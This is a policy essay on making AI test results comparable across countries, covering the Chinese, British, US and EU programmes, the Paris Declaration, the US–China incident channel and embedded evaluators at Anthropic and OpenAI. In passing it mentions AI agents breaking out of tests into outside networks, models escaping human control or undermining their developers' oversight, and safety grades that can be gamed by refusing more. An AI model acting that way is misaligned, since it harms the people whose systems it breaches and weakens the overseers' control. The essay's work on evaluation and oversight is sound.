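- foundational support
- general technology
- core technology
- technical standards for metrology
- a metrology service industry
- the use of AI in metrology itself

China's regulator wants AI performance to become measurable, comparable and traceable. According to *Advancing AI Metrology Capabilities* (Tang, 2026), the state will support national research centres and the development of standard measuring devices based on China's own intellectual property. The work will cover algorithms, computing efficiency and data quality. Researchers will also look for ways to monitor the internal states of AI systems, since algorithms whose decisions nobody can explain are one cause of inaccurate measurement. The regulator's guideline applies to 14 sectors, including manufacturing,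 healthcare and transport, where researchers will study quantities such as the reliability of diagnostic algorithms. Pilot projects will start in healthcare and in regulators' supervision work.

Unlike computing efficiency, the reliability of a diagnostic algorithm has no physical unit, so the guideline provides for standard reference datasets. Suppose that China's reference set contains 10,000 chest scans, and a program finds the disease in 94% of the scans that show it. Another country tests the same program on its own reference scans and gets 88%. Each result is traceable to a national reference, but the two countries cannot compare their results until someone runs the same programs on both sets.

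Chinese officials want to share datasets for both training and testing AI. These aims conflict, because a program trained on the test scans will get a misleadingly high score. The guideline lists test datasets separately from reference datasets, so the regulator could share the reference datasets and keep the test datasets hidden.

### A British centre and an American hidden test

The UK government has put £10.5 million into a Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the national metrology institute. ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means* describes the centre's main task as helping companies and researchers develop and pilot tools for checking AI systems, so that these tools reach the market sooner. The government presents the centre largely as economic policy and wants it to make the UK a global leader in AI innovation. But unlike most AI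 safety institutes, NPL has long experience of comparing its measurements with those of foreign institutes.

NIST's July 2026 testing programme, Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), uses datasets that developers never see. Developers can submit models voluntarily, and researchers can contribute datasets and find out how leading models perform on them. PYMNTS reports that NIST is starting with models that process images as well as text, and with three subjects: quantum science, genomics and video for public safety. The programme will grow in four phases, and the first will include only a few outside models.

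NIST warns that results on so few datasets don't predict how a model will perform in general, and that publishing a result doesn't amount to government approval. Mistakes in answer keys are common, as the τ-bench airline tasks showed, and a foreign regulator can't look for them in a hidden dataset. NIST could show the questions to foreign experts, but every additional reader makes a leak more likely.

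### The EU's accuracy rule has no number yet

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, including many used in education, law enforcement and medical devices, to have an "appropriate level of accuracy". (General-purpose models such as GPT-6.2 come under separate rules and the Code of Practice.) The Act does not specify a metric or a minimum score. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2026) describes two mechanisms that are supposed to fill this gap.

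The EU relies mainly on harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request. Using them is voluntary, but once the EU has listed a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it complies with the part of the law it covers. The standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, is still a draft. The Commission must also encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but it is uncertain whether anyone is developing them.

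The law was due to apply before the standards were ready. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the rules for high-risk uses such as education and law enforcement from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the finished standard to cover procedure, such as how to choose and document a metric, and to leave the acceptable level to companies and enforcement authorities. They illustrate the difficulty with an app that has a claimed accuracy of 99.8% in detecting melanoma, a skin cancer. Suppose 20 of 10,000 users have melanoma. An app that always returns "no melanoma" is 99.8% accurate but finds none of them. A much better app might find 18 of the 20 and wrongly alarm 5% of the healthy users, or about 500 people, and it would be only 95% accurate.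 Two countries could agree on all of these figures and still disagree about whether 18 early diagnoses justify 500 false alarms, because that is a question about values.

The Chinese, American and European programmes hardly overlap in what they measure first, and none starts with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Most testing for those dangers happens outside these programmes, for example at UK AISI and NIST's centre for AI standards.

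### From the September call to the Paris Declaration

On 22 September 2026 the Dutch government published a call for tighter control of frontier models, the most capable AI models. Leaders and ministers of 21 countries had signed it, along with the European Commission. The signatories include Germany, Canada, Norway, Finland, the Netherlands, Spain, Australia and Singapore (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India did not sign.

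Seven weeks later, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought together about 50 leaders, company executives and researchers, many of them by video, to agree on the Paris Declaration. (The French government calls it the Paris Call.) The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists these signatories:

- **Governments:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom
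- **Companies:** OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Hugging Face, Cohere, Synthesia, Domyn and Black Forest Labs

The lists of signatories vary because the declaration is open to new endorsements. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) leaves out Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK but includes a tenth company, Sakana AI, and four civil society organisations: LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French think tank Ifri. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting.

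Macron secured signatures from France, Japan and the UK, three important governments that had stayed out of the September call. But Germany, Australia, Spain, Singapore and the Commission are not on either list of Paris signatories. Of the Network's ten members, only Canada, France, Japan and the UK signed in their own name.

The Paris text is also weaker in several places:

| | September call | Paris Declaration |
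|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Mandatory | Only where national standards require them |
| Outside evaluators | Enough access to assess the risks | Developers support evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Common measures | Governments coordinate standards | Common framework, standard format for findings, shared repository |
| Danger thresholds | A possible new body would convene states when a model crosses an agreed threshold | None |
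| Incidents | Governments share reports of serious ones | Signatories see value in aligning how they classify and report them |
| Company signatures | None | Nine or ten |

The last row probably explains much of the rest of the table, since companies were unlikely to sign a demand for mandatory tests of their own products. Their signatures are useful because the companies hold most of the evidence. Anthropic signed the Paris Declaration but is not a founder of the Appia Foundation, which is writing industry criteria. Google is a founder of Appia but did not sign the declaration. Meta and the Chinese developers belong to neither group.

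### What the Paris signatories promised to measure

Under the Paris Declaration of 2026, policymakers, researchers and developers are to establish a common framework for evaluation and risk management, with shared technical standards, tools and methods. The focus is on misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on models escaping human control. Evaluators' measures are least settled for these dangers, so the signatories face a harder task than any of the national programmes.

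They also agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standardised format and to create a public repository, which could contain benchmarking tools, risk assessments, stress-test results and red-teaming protocols. The repository would help institutes with little money, which could run its tools on models used in their own countries. The standard format would help if every score came with its test setup and uncertainty. Without them, GPT-6.2's scores of 100% and 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 would appear in the same column.

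Limiting the promise to "non-sensitive" results could remove much of its value. Results on biology and hacking are the most sensitive and the most relevant to the framework. A company could publish its mathematics scores, withhold its virology scores and still keep its promise.

The Network's role is also vague. The signatories recognise that it can help make methods and results "more comparable and accessible to countries across different regions", but they give it no task, deadline or money.

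The French AI safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power, and Stanciuc points out that it sets no shared limits on risk. The signatories also didn't agree to accept each other's test results, but they did promise to comply with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". The word "recognized" could cover foreign standards that a government accepts, so a later recognition agreement would fit the text.

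Even the published versions differ on whether promises should be verifiable. In Canada's version, the participants agree that results are urgently needed in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version add "verification", but only in the introduction, and none of the commitments specifies who would verify what.

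The next opportunity may be the G20, which includes the United States and China. The UK takes over the presidency for 2027, and Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reports that the British government wants to put international AI norms on the agenda.

### The US–China channel for AI incidents

The United States and China have held separate talks with each other. Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, met on 20 September and discussed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Later that week, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a communication channel for incidents and a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits. In their announcements, the American government calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the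 Chinese government calls it the "AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Trump dislikes the term "AI" and came up with "Super Intelligence", so the two names may not reflect any difference in substance.

The more important gap is the lack of an alert threshold. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, neither government had publicly said by 17 November which incidents require a warning, who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. They hadn't announced a date for the November talks either. Bessent expected the talks to cover checks on advanced systems before release, but China's public summary didn't mention such checks.

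Christopher LaRoche warns in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, as quoted by EconoTimes, that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. Suppose a Chinese company's agent breaks out of a test and into an American hospital's network, as American models have broken into outside companies' systems. Chinese officials might consider this too minor to report, while American officials might suspect espionage.

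The channel could work with a rough severity scale, and neither country would have to reveal how it tests models. It may therefore produce the first AI measure that the two governments agree on, although that measure would cover harm that has already happened, not what a new model can do.

### Whose standard will prevail?

A country gains when its standard becomes the international one, because its companies already meet it. The Chinese think tank CCID, quoted by Huanqiu, wants China to have more say in global standards for AI devices such as phones and glasses, partly to lower technical barriers for Chinese exporters. In a 2024 guide on AI standards, translated by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, the Chinese government aimed to help write more than 20 international standards by 2026. The British want their measurement centre to strengthen the UK's lead, and OpenAI wants the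 United States to lead on global standards. In November, the US and eight partners agreed to protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*.

Metrology offers a way to avoid this contest, because national institutes can compare results without adopting each other's equipment. The American and Chinese institutes both do this under the CIPM arrangement. In AI testing, China could keep its measuring devices and NIST could keep its hidden datasets if both sometimes tested the same model and published the difference between their results.

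Some experts from the two sides already work together. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends coordinating safety evaluations to produce comparable and reviewable evidence. Two Chinese academics and one from the University of Cambridge led the work. Contributors came from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, the British Standards Institution, and two signatories of the Paris Declaration, SaferAI and AI Safety Connect. The report doesn't represent any government's position, but it suggests that the two sides aren't divided over the basic idea of comparable evidence.

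### Secret tests

Governments have good reasons to keep some tests of dangerous AI abilities secret. Governments that trust each other could copy the European smart-card evaluators, who share attack methods only within an approved group, or the confidential inspections of chemical laboratories.

Such arrangements would be hard to extend to the United States and China, because there is no group of evaluators that both countries trust. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests in the first EconoTimes article that the two countries might begin by exchanging limited technical information that reveals no sensitive details. For example, each could run a harmless public benchmark on the same open model to learn whether their laboratories get the same score, without showing the other any dangerous questions.

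### How much risk to accept

Countries disagree about acceptable risk, but as the different limits on atrazine showed, they can accept the same data without settling that disagreement.

Letting each country set its own limit works well for pesticides because the people who drink the water live under the limit their own authorities chose. It also works for a melanoma app. It works much less well for a model that could help someone cause a pandemic, since people in a country with a strict limit would also suffer if another country's limit were too loose. The Paris signatories describe the risks of frontier models as "inherently global", yet they set no common limit. For harm that crosses borders, governments would need at least a common minimum threshold as well as shared data. The new body proposed in September was meant to deal with such thresholds.

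### American opposition to regulation

On 19 November 2026 Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, November 2026). Several leading developers are American, so an arrangement without the United States would lack authority over many of the most important models.

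Measurement doesn't have to wait for regulation, however. NIST's guidance and testing programme are voluntary, its AI centre tested Kimi K3 jointly with the British, and Bessent wants to discuss pre-release checks with China. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Declaration, although their government did not. But a company can stop taking part in voluntary measurement when it expects a bad result. Foreign governments could require participation for access to their markets, but the American government might treat that as the kind of regulation it opposes.

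### Slow standards bodies

AI models are changing faster than standards and rules are being finished. The ISO and IEC specification on uncertainty in AI systems has been in preparation since August 2024, and EU negotiators had to delay the bloc's rules for high-risk AI systems by 16 months. OpenAI went from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 in two months.

Formal standards take time partly because standards bodies consult widely and seek consensus, which is why companies and courts take the results seriously. Smaller groups can publish interim guidance. The Network published its first best practice document about seven months after its members met in San Diego, and the EU's Code of Practice serves until there are standards for general-purpose models. These documents cover less ground or have less authority than a formal standard, but governments can revise them faster when the models change.

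### Unequal capacity to test

Many countries couldn't yet check another country's results. For the World Internet Conference, researchers used 22 indicators to assess how prepared 24 countries were to govern frontier AI. Most countries had suitable institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation and verification. At most seven (fewer than 30%) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The researchers relied on public information up to the end of August 2026, so they may have missed confidential arrangements. Adan and colleagues showed that capacity is also uneven inside the Network.

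Some countries could use results without producing them, as the consuming members of the Common Criteria do. The September signatories wanted every region to have access to trusted evaluation, and the Paris repository would provide free tools. But tools are of little use without staff, computing power and access to the models.

A foreign institute that tests AI models through an ordinary customer account can lose access suddenly. In June 2026, Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a US export-control decision. The Dutch state secretary for economic affairs, Aerdts (2026), confirmed to parliament that all users had lost access, including those in the Netherlands and the rest of Europe, and that Europe had no say in the decision. Any institute testing these models through a customer account would have had to stop.

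## What a global system for AI test results would require

An institute that loses access to a model can still use another country's test results, provided it knows what they measure. Governments could exchange seven kinds of measure:

| Measure | Type of scale | Treatment of uncertainty | Resistance to gaming | Readiness for international use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on fixed tasks | Ratio for tasks solved, at most ordinal for ability | Good for chance, weak for graders and elicitation | Low with public tasks, better with hidden ones | Ready where a program can mark the answers |
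| Calibration | Numerical, but only for one set of questions | Repeat runs give a range, which depends on the prompt | Low for calibration error alone, since a model can always state its average success rate | Possible for defined uses, such as medical questions |
| Safety grades | Ordinal | Small error from chance, large error from graders | Hidden prompts help, but refusing more requests raises the grade | Usable for comparing ordinary chatbots |
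| Task length | Ratio for hours, rougher for ability | Wide published intervals | Moderate, because a few long tasks can sway the result | Good for trends, poor for pass marks |
| Capability thresholds | Ordinal | Usually a judgement without a range | Low while developers judge themselves | Ready only as a trigger for precautions |
| Probabilities of harm | Ratio in form, but summaries of expert belief | Estimates can differ tenfold between groups of experts | Low, since the choice of experts matters and events rarely test the estimates | Not ready |
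| Incident grades | Ordinal | No range, and seldom a count of hours in use | Low while companies choose what to disclose | Close, if governments agree on definitions |

The measures that are closest to ready are the least informative about danger. For example, a score on a fixed set of hacking tasks is fairly easy to reproduce, but a government still has to work out what the score implies about the risk to hospitals and power grids.

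### One index or several measures?

Ministers would find a single number easier to use than seven measures. An index can also compare models that never took the same test, if their tests overlap with those of other models. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this by jointly estimating the difficulty of many benchmarks and the ability of many models.

METR used Anthropic's version of that index to study how fast the company's models are improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. A law that took effect when the rate of progress doubled could apply or not, depending on analytical choices that few legislators would know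 about.

An index also hides differences that matter for safeguards. Suppose one model solves 80% of a set of hacking tasks and 20% of a set of biology tasks, and another does the reverse. Both average 50%, but the first needs protection against misuse by hackers and the second needs filters on biology questions. If a regulator capped the average at 60%, a developer could offset a higher hacking score with a lower biology score. An index is useful for tracking trends, but regulators should base decisions about safeguards on a separate score for each ability.

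### Nine requirements

The table lists the requirements in order of dependence.

| Requirement | What exists | Who could supply the rest | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined measurands | Definitions for single benchmarks | The Network and metrology institutes | Agreed definitions for biology, hacking and loss of control |
| A fixed record of model version and test setup | The Network's rules on logs, OpenAI's disclosure list | Standards bodies, with developers | One compulsory format |
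| Reference tests and reference models | Public benchmarks, NIST's hidden datasets, open models | NIST, the UK's NPL, China's planned centres | A fixed model with an agreed score |
| Uncertainty budgets | NIST's statistics, the metrologists' Guide | Metrology institutes | Rules for graders, contamination and elicitation |
| Repeated interlaboratory comparison | Three joint exercises | The Network | Independent reruns and a criterion for agreement |
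| Accredited evaluators with enough access | ISO/IEC 17025, evaluators inside two companies | Accreditation bodies, developers, legislators | Accreditation for specific AI safety tests, and access that a company can't withdraw |
| Protected channels for sensitive results | Models in chemicals and smart cards | Governments | A way for foreign regulators to check withheld evidence |
| Expiry and retesting | Certificates for single versions of IT products | Standards bodies and evaluators | A rule for which changes end a result's validity |
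| A legal duty to accept the data | The OECD decision on chemicals | Legislatures | Any such duty for AI |

An accreditation body can't judge whether a laboratory runs a test well until somebody has defined the test. Without such definitions, a law requiring regulators to accept "AI safety data" would oblige them to accept almost anything.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the debate about auditing AI companies has skipped the early steps, and that companies' claims about loss of control are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra wants outside researchers to investigate open questions and publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other companies can try the same methods and other scientists can judge the evaluators. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, find a similar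 problem with vocabulary. One team's "robustness claim" may differ substantially from another's.

Cotra's objection is strong for loss of control, where nobody knows yet what to measure, but weaker for hacking, where a model either solves a task or doesn't. Governments could begin exchanging the results of hacking tests while researchers are still studying loss of control.

Definitions must also allow for local differences. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an essay published on the OECD's AI policy site but representing only its authors' views, recommends balancing standardisation with customisation for languages, cultures and uses. A common core with local additions would allow this, though only the core results would be comparable across borders. Most hacking tasks can stay the same everywhere, but a test of how a chatbot answers suicidal teenagers needs local emergency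 numbers and prompts written in each language.

Building this system will take years. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) studied nanomaterials, environmental data, telecommunications and the web, and one of its main lessons is to standardise definitions and measurement early. Its roadmap for governments puts early standardisation in the first 18 months, verification systems in months 24 to 48 and cross-border integration in months 36 to 60. A programme that began in January 2027 would start cross-border integration around the beginning of 2030, so governments will need interim rules until then.

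### A model that every laboratory has tested

A reference model would be the cheapest missing piece to supply. Several experienced institutes could independently run the same test on an open model and agree on a value, such as 52% give or take 2 points. Every other laboratory would run that test on the same model before testing anything new. A laboratory that got 45% would know that something was wrong with its software or settings, just as a technician who weighs a known 1 kg mass and reads 0.98 kg knows that the balance is off.

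The model's weights (the numbers that training produces) must be available for anyone to download. Laboratories can then compare a checksum, a short code computed from the file, to confirm that they all have the same model. A company's online model is unsuitable because the company can change or withdraw it. Different chips and software can still change the output slightly, so the agreed value needs its own stated uncertainty.

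This check could have revealed the mistake in Singapore's first GSM8K score without the help of two other institutes.

Institutes would need several reference models of different abilities and would have to add stronger ones over time, because a model that fails every difficult task can't be used to check whether a laboratory handles difficult tasks properly. They should also keep some reference values secret, since a laboratory that knows the right value may stop looking for errors once it gets that value.

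### What evaluators may see and publish

Outside evaluators can test a public model through an ordinary account, but this doesn't show them how the company trained the model or what the company's unreleased models do. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both announced that outside evaluators would work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some evidence would help criminals or competitors if the company published it, so evaluators see it and report their conclusions. Anthropic gave this access to METR staff. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, announcing assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

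The terms of embedded evaluations differ considerably. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) describes METR's arrangement with Anthropic. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (Transluce) give the length and aims of two of the OpenAI pilots, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes further conditions.

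| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Internal tools, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
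| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Free only with employees whom OpenAI has approved | Not specified in the announcement |
| Redactions | Narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publishing | No veto | Nothing learned from staff unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

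In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access", but Transluce says its access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

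Giving an evaluator more access does not make it independent. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. METR itself discloses these ties. Its funding is less of a concern, since METR is funded by donations and took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

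METR is willing to contradict Anthropic in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks, but a bank can't make its examiners leave. Only a law could give AI evaluators the same position.

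Access to models doesn't by itself make test results comparable. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, argues in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests also matter. Apollo is looking for models that undermine their developers' control, while Goodfire is studying models' internals, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Both could do excellent work without producing a result that anyone could compare with one from Anthropic. A better precedent is the single assessment in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

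A foreign regulator can at least ask what an evaluator could see. Apollo and Transluce may both explain publicly how OpenAI's restrictions affected their conclusions. Transluce will record its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. If every evaluator did this, a regulator could tell a report based on full training records from one based on a few approved transcripts. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish. A delay is sensible for a security flaw, but the standard should set a deadline, or a company could hold back an awkward finding until it has replaced the model.

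### Getting sensitive evidence across a border

Without a protected channel for commercially sensitive information, outsiders can struggle to verify an evaluator's work. A committee of the British parliament asked Anthropic about the redactions in METR's report on how much AI speeds up the company's research. In the first week of December 2026, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied that the company could not provide the unredacted report or the missing information because it is commercially sensitive. White accepted that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work.

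Anthropic's caution is understandable, but the committee has to trust METR's summary or do without it. An inspector trusted by both governments could instead read the evidence on the company's premises and report only whether it supports the published conclusion, much like an inspector of chemical laboratories. Governments would have to agree on who qualifies, what the inspector may pass on and what happens after a leak. In OpenAI's narrower version, Transluce's unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but that committee belongs to the organisation under assessment.

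Each additional organization that receives a developer's secrets gives thieves another target. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole an access key for public AI models in March and probed its systems in May, trying but failing to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by accident. METR believes they got no sensitive information from either attack. It monitors its systems automatically and has security tests and audits at least once a year (METR, 2026). A small national institute would need similar protection before a developer could reasonably send it anything secret.

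### Expiry dates and legal duties

Lee and colleagues point out that many organisations build on another company's model, which can change without their control or even their knowledge. Retesting after an update therefore works only if the model's developer announces every change.

Lee and colleagues also propose a registry of verified safety cases, where oversight bodies could compare systems and trace changes. The same registry could hold test results and mark a result as expired when the model changes, as the metrologists' database greys out a claim that an institute can no longer support.

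The legal duty comes last because it makes all the other weaknesses binding. It doesn't require countries to have the same rules. According to the essay on the OECD site, tests can be voluntary in one country and compulsory in another and still save companies money, provided the tests are alike. In the United States, for example, an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for government tests of frontier models, and the NIST centre has testing agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI. Other countries could accept the results of those tests, although no American law requires a developer to take part.

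### One result, from country A to country B

Suppose all nine requirements are in place and an institute in country A tests a model's hacking ability. All the figures in this example are invented.

1. The institute defines the measurand as the share of 200 fixed hacking tasks that version 4.2 of the model solves with its safeguards off, a stated set of tools and a limit of two million tokens per attempt. It records all of this in the common format.
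2. It tests a reference model, gets a score within the agreed range and then tests version 4.2, five times per task. The model solves 46%.
3. It draws up an uncertainty budget. The standard uncertainty is 0.8 points for chance in repeated attempts, 1.5 for the institute's software and 1.0 for the cloud provider. Together they make 2.0 points, or about 4 after doubling. The choice of tasks adds another 3.0 points, which raises the doubled figure to about 7. The result is 46% ± 4 for these tasks and 46% ± 7 for tasks of this kind.
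4. An institute in country C runs the same tasks independently and gets 42% ± 4. The difference of 4 points, divided by √(4² + 4²), gives an *E*ₙ of 0.7, so the two results agree.
5. The regulator in country B receives the result and the record. The tasks and logs stay in country A, where an inspector whom country B trusts has checked them.
6. The regulator confirms in the registry that version 4.2 is the one on sale in country B and that the result has not expired.
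7. Country B's law obliges the regulator to accept the data, and the regulator then makes its own decision.

Both countries require extra safeguards for models that can solve 50% of such tasks. Country A uses the best estimate, 46%, so it doesn't require them. Country B requires them unless the whole range is below 50%, and the range reaches 53%, so the safeguards are required there. Country B's regulator has not repeated any tests or adopted country A's decision. It could still ask how much work the institute put into elicitation.

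Today, the institute could complete the first step and most of the third. No reference model has an agreed score, so the institute couldn't rule out a fault in its own software. Other institutes probably wouldn't repeat the test, because the Network's members have mostly divided up the work since 2024. The regulator in country B might receive a chart with error bars but no explanation of whether they apply to these 200 tasks or to hacking tasks in general. It would have no inspector to send or registry to consult. If the developer released version 4.3 the following week, nobody would have to tell the regulator whether the result still applied.

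Even perfect laboratory work would not get the claim through the last step, because no law would oblige the regulator to accept the result.

### Who should run the system?

Safety institutes have the most relevant experience. According to the essay on the OECD site, 11 jurisdictions have one, and some institutes test unreleased models. But they mostly depend on developers' goodwill, and a new government can change an institute's name and purpose, as happened in Britain and the United States.

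Standards bodies and metrology institutes are less exposed to politics and know how to run comparisons. China and the United States already belong to the same metrology arrangement. But these organisations work slowly, and few of their staff know how to test whether an AI model can hack into a bank's computer systems.

Companies could write criteria faster than either, but they would be judging their own products, so they should draft the format for evidence and not the pass marks.

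A system run by the United Nations would give a say to the many countries that have no AI safety institute. The General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in 2025, but the panel summarises research and does not test models. An organisation with almost 200 members would also struggle to keep a set of hacking tasks secret.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a more powerful body, an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would grow out of the safety institutes' network, develop common safeguards and later inspect data centres. Only countries with certified rules for frontier AI could import the most advanced chips.

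This would give countries and companies a strong reason to take part, which recognition agreements do not. The plan is conceivable because the supply chain for advanced chips is so concentrated. According to Belfield, many steps in making them involve only one to three companies, while each sensitive nuclear item has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Computing power is also easy to measure, since the number of calculations in a training run can be counted on a ratio scale. But it measures what went into a model rather than what the model can do, and Belfield accepts that the plan would lose much of its appeal if developers found ways to train dangerous models with much less computing power.

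The politics have also changed since 2024. Belfield built partly on an American executive order that required extra scrutiny of models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Faveri and colleagues record that President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. An agency that can withhold chips would need firm support from the United States, whose companies design most of them.

A division of labour looks more achievable. Safety institutes would design and run the dangerous tests, metrology institutes would organise the comparisons, and the existing accreditation system would check the laboratories. The Network could start this without a treaty. This arrangement would have less power than Belfield's agency, and companies could refuse to take part without penalty until some government made testing a condition of sale.

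### Allies first, or China from the start?

Belfield would start with agreements between allies and leave agreements with adversaries until last. Most successful recognition arrangements also started with a limited group. Such a group can admit others once its rules work.

But countries that are left out at the start don't always join later. China, for example, is still outside the chemicals system. A club of allies would also choose its tasks and reference models without Chinese developers, who could then fairly object that the tests suit their competitors. By the time China considered joining, it might have its own reference datasets and certified laboratories, and neither side would want to start again.

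Which countries take part should depend on how sensitive the test is. Comparisons on open models and public benchmarks reveal no secrets, so there is little reason to leave China out of them. Tests of biological weapons knowledge would have to stay within a smaller group for now. Both groups should use the same format for results and the same rules for uncertainty, because otherwise the two systems would be hard to join later.
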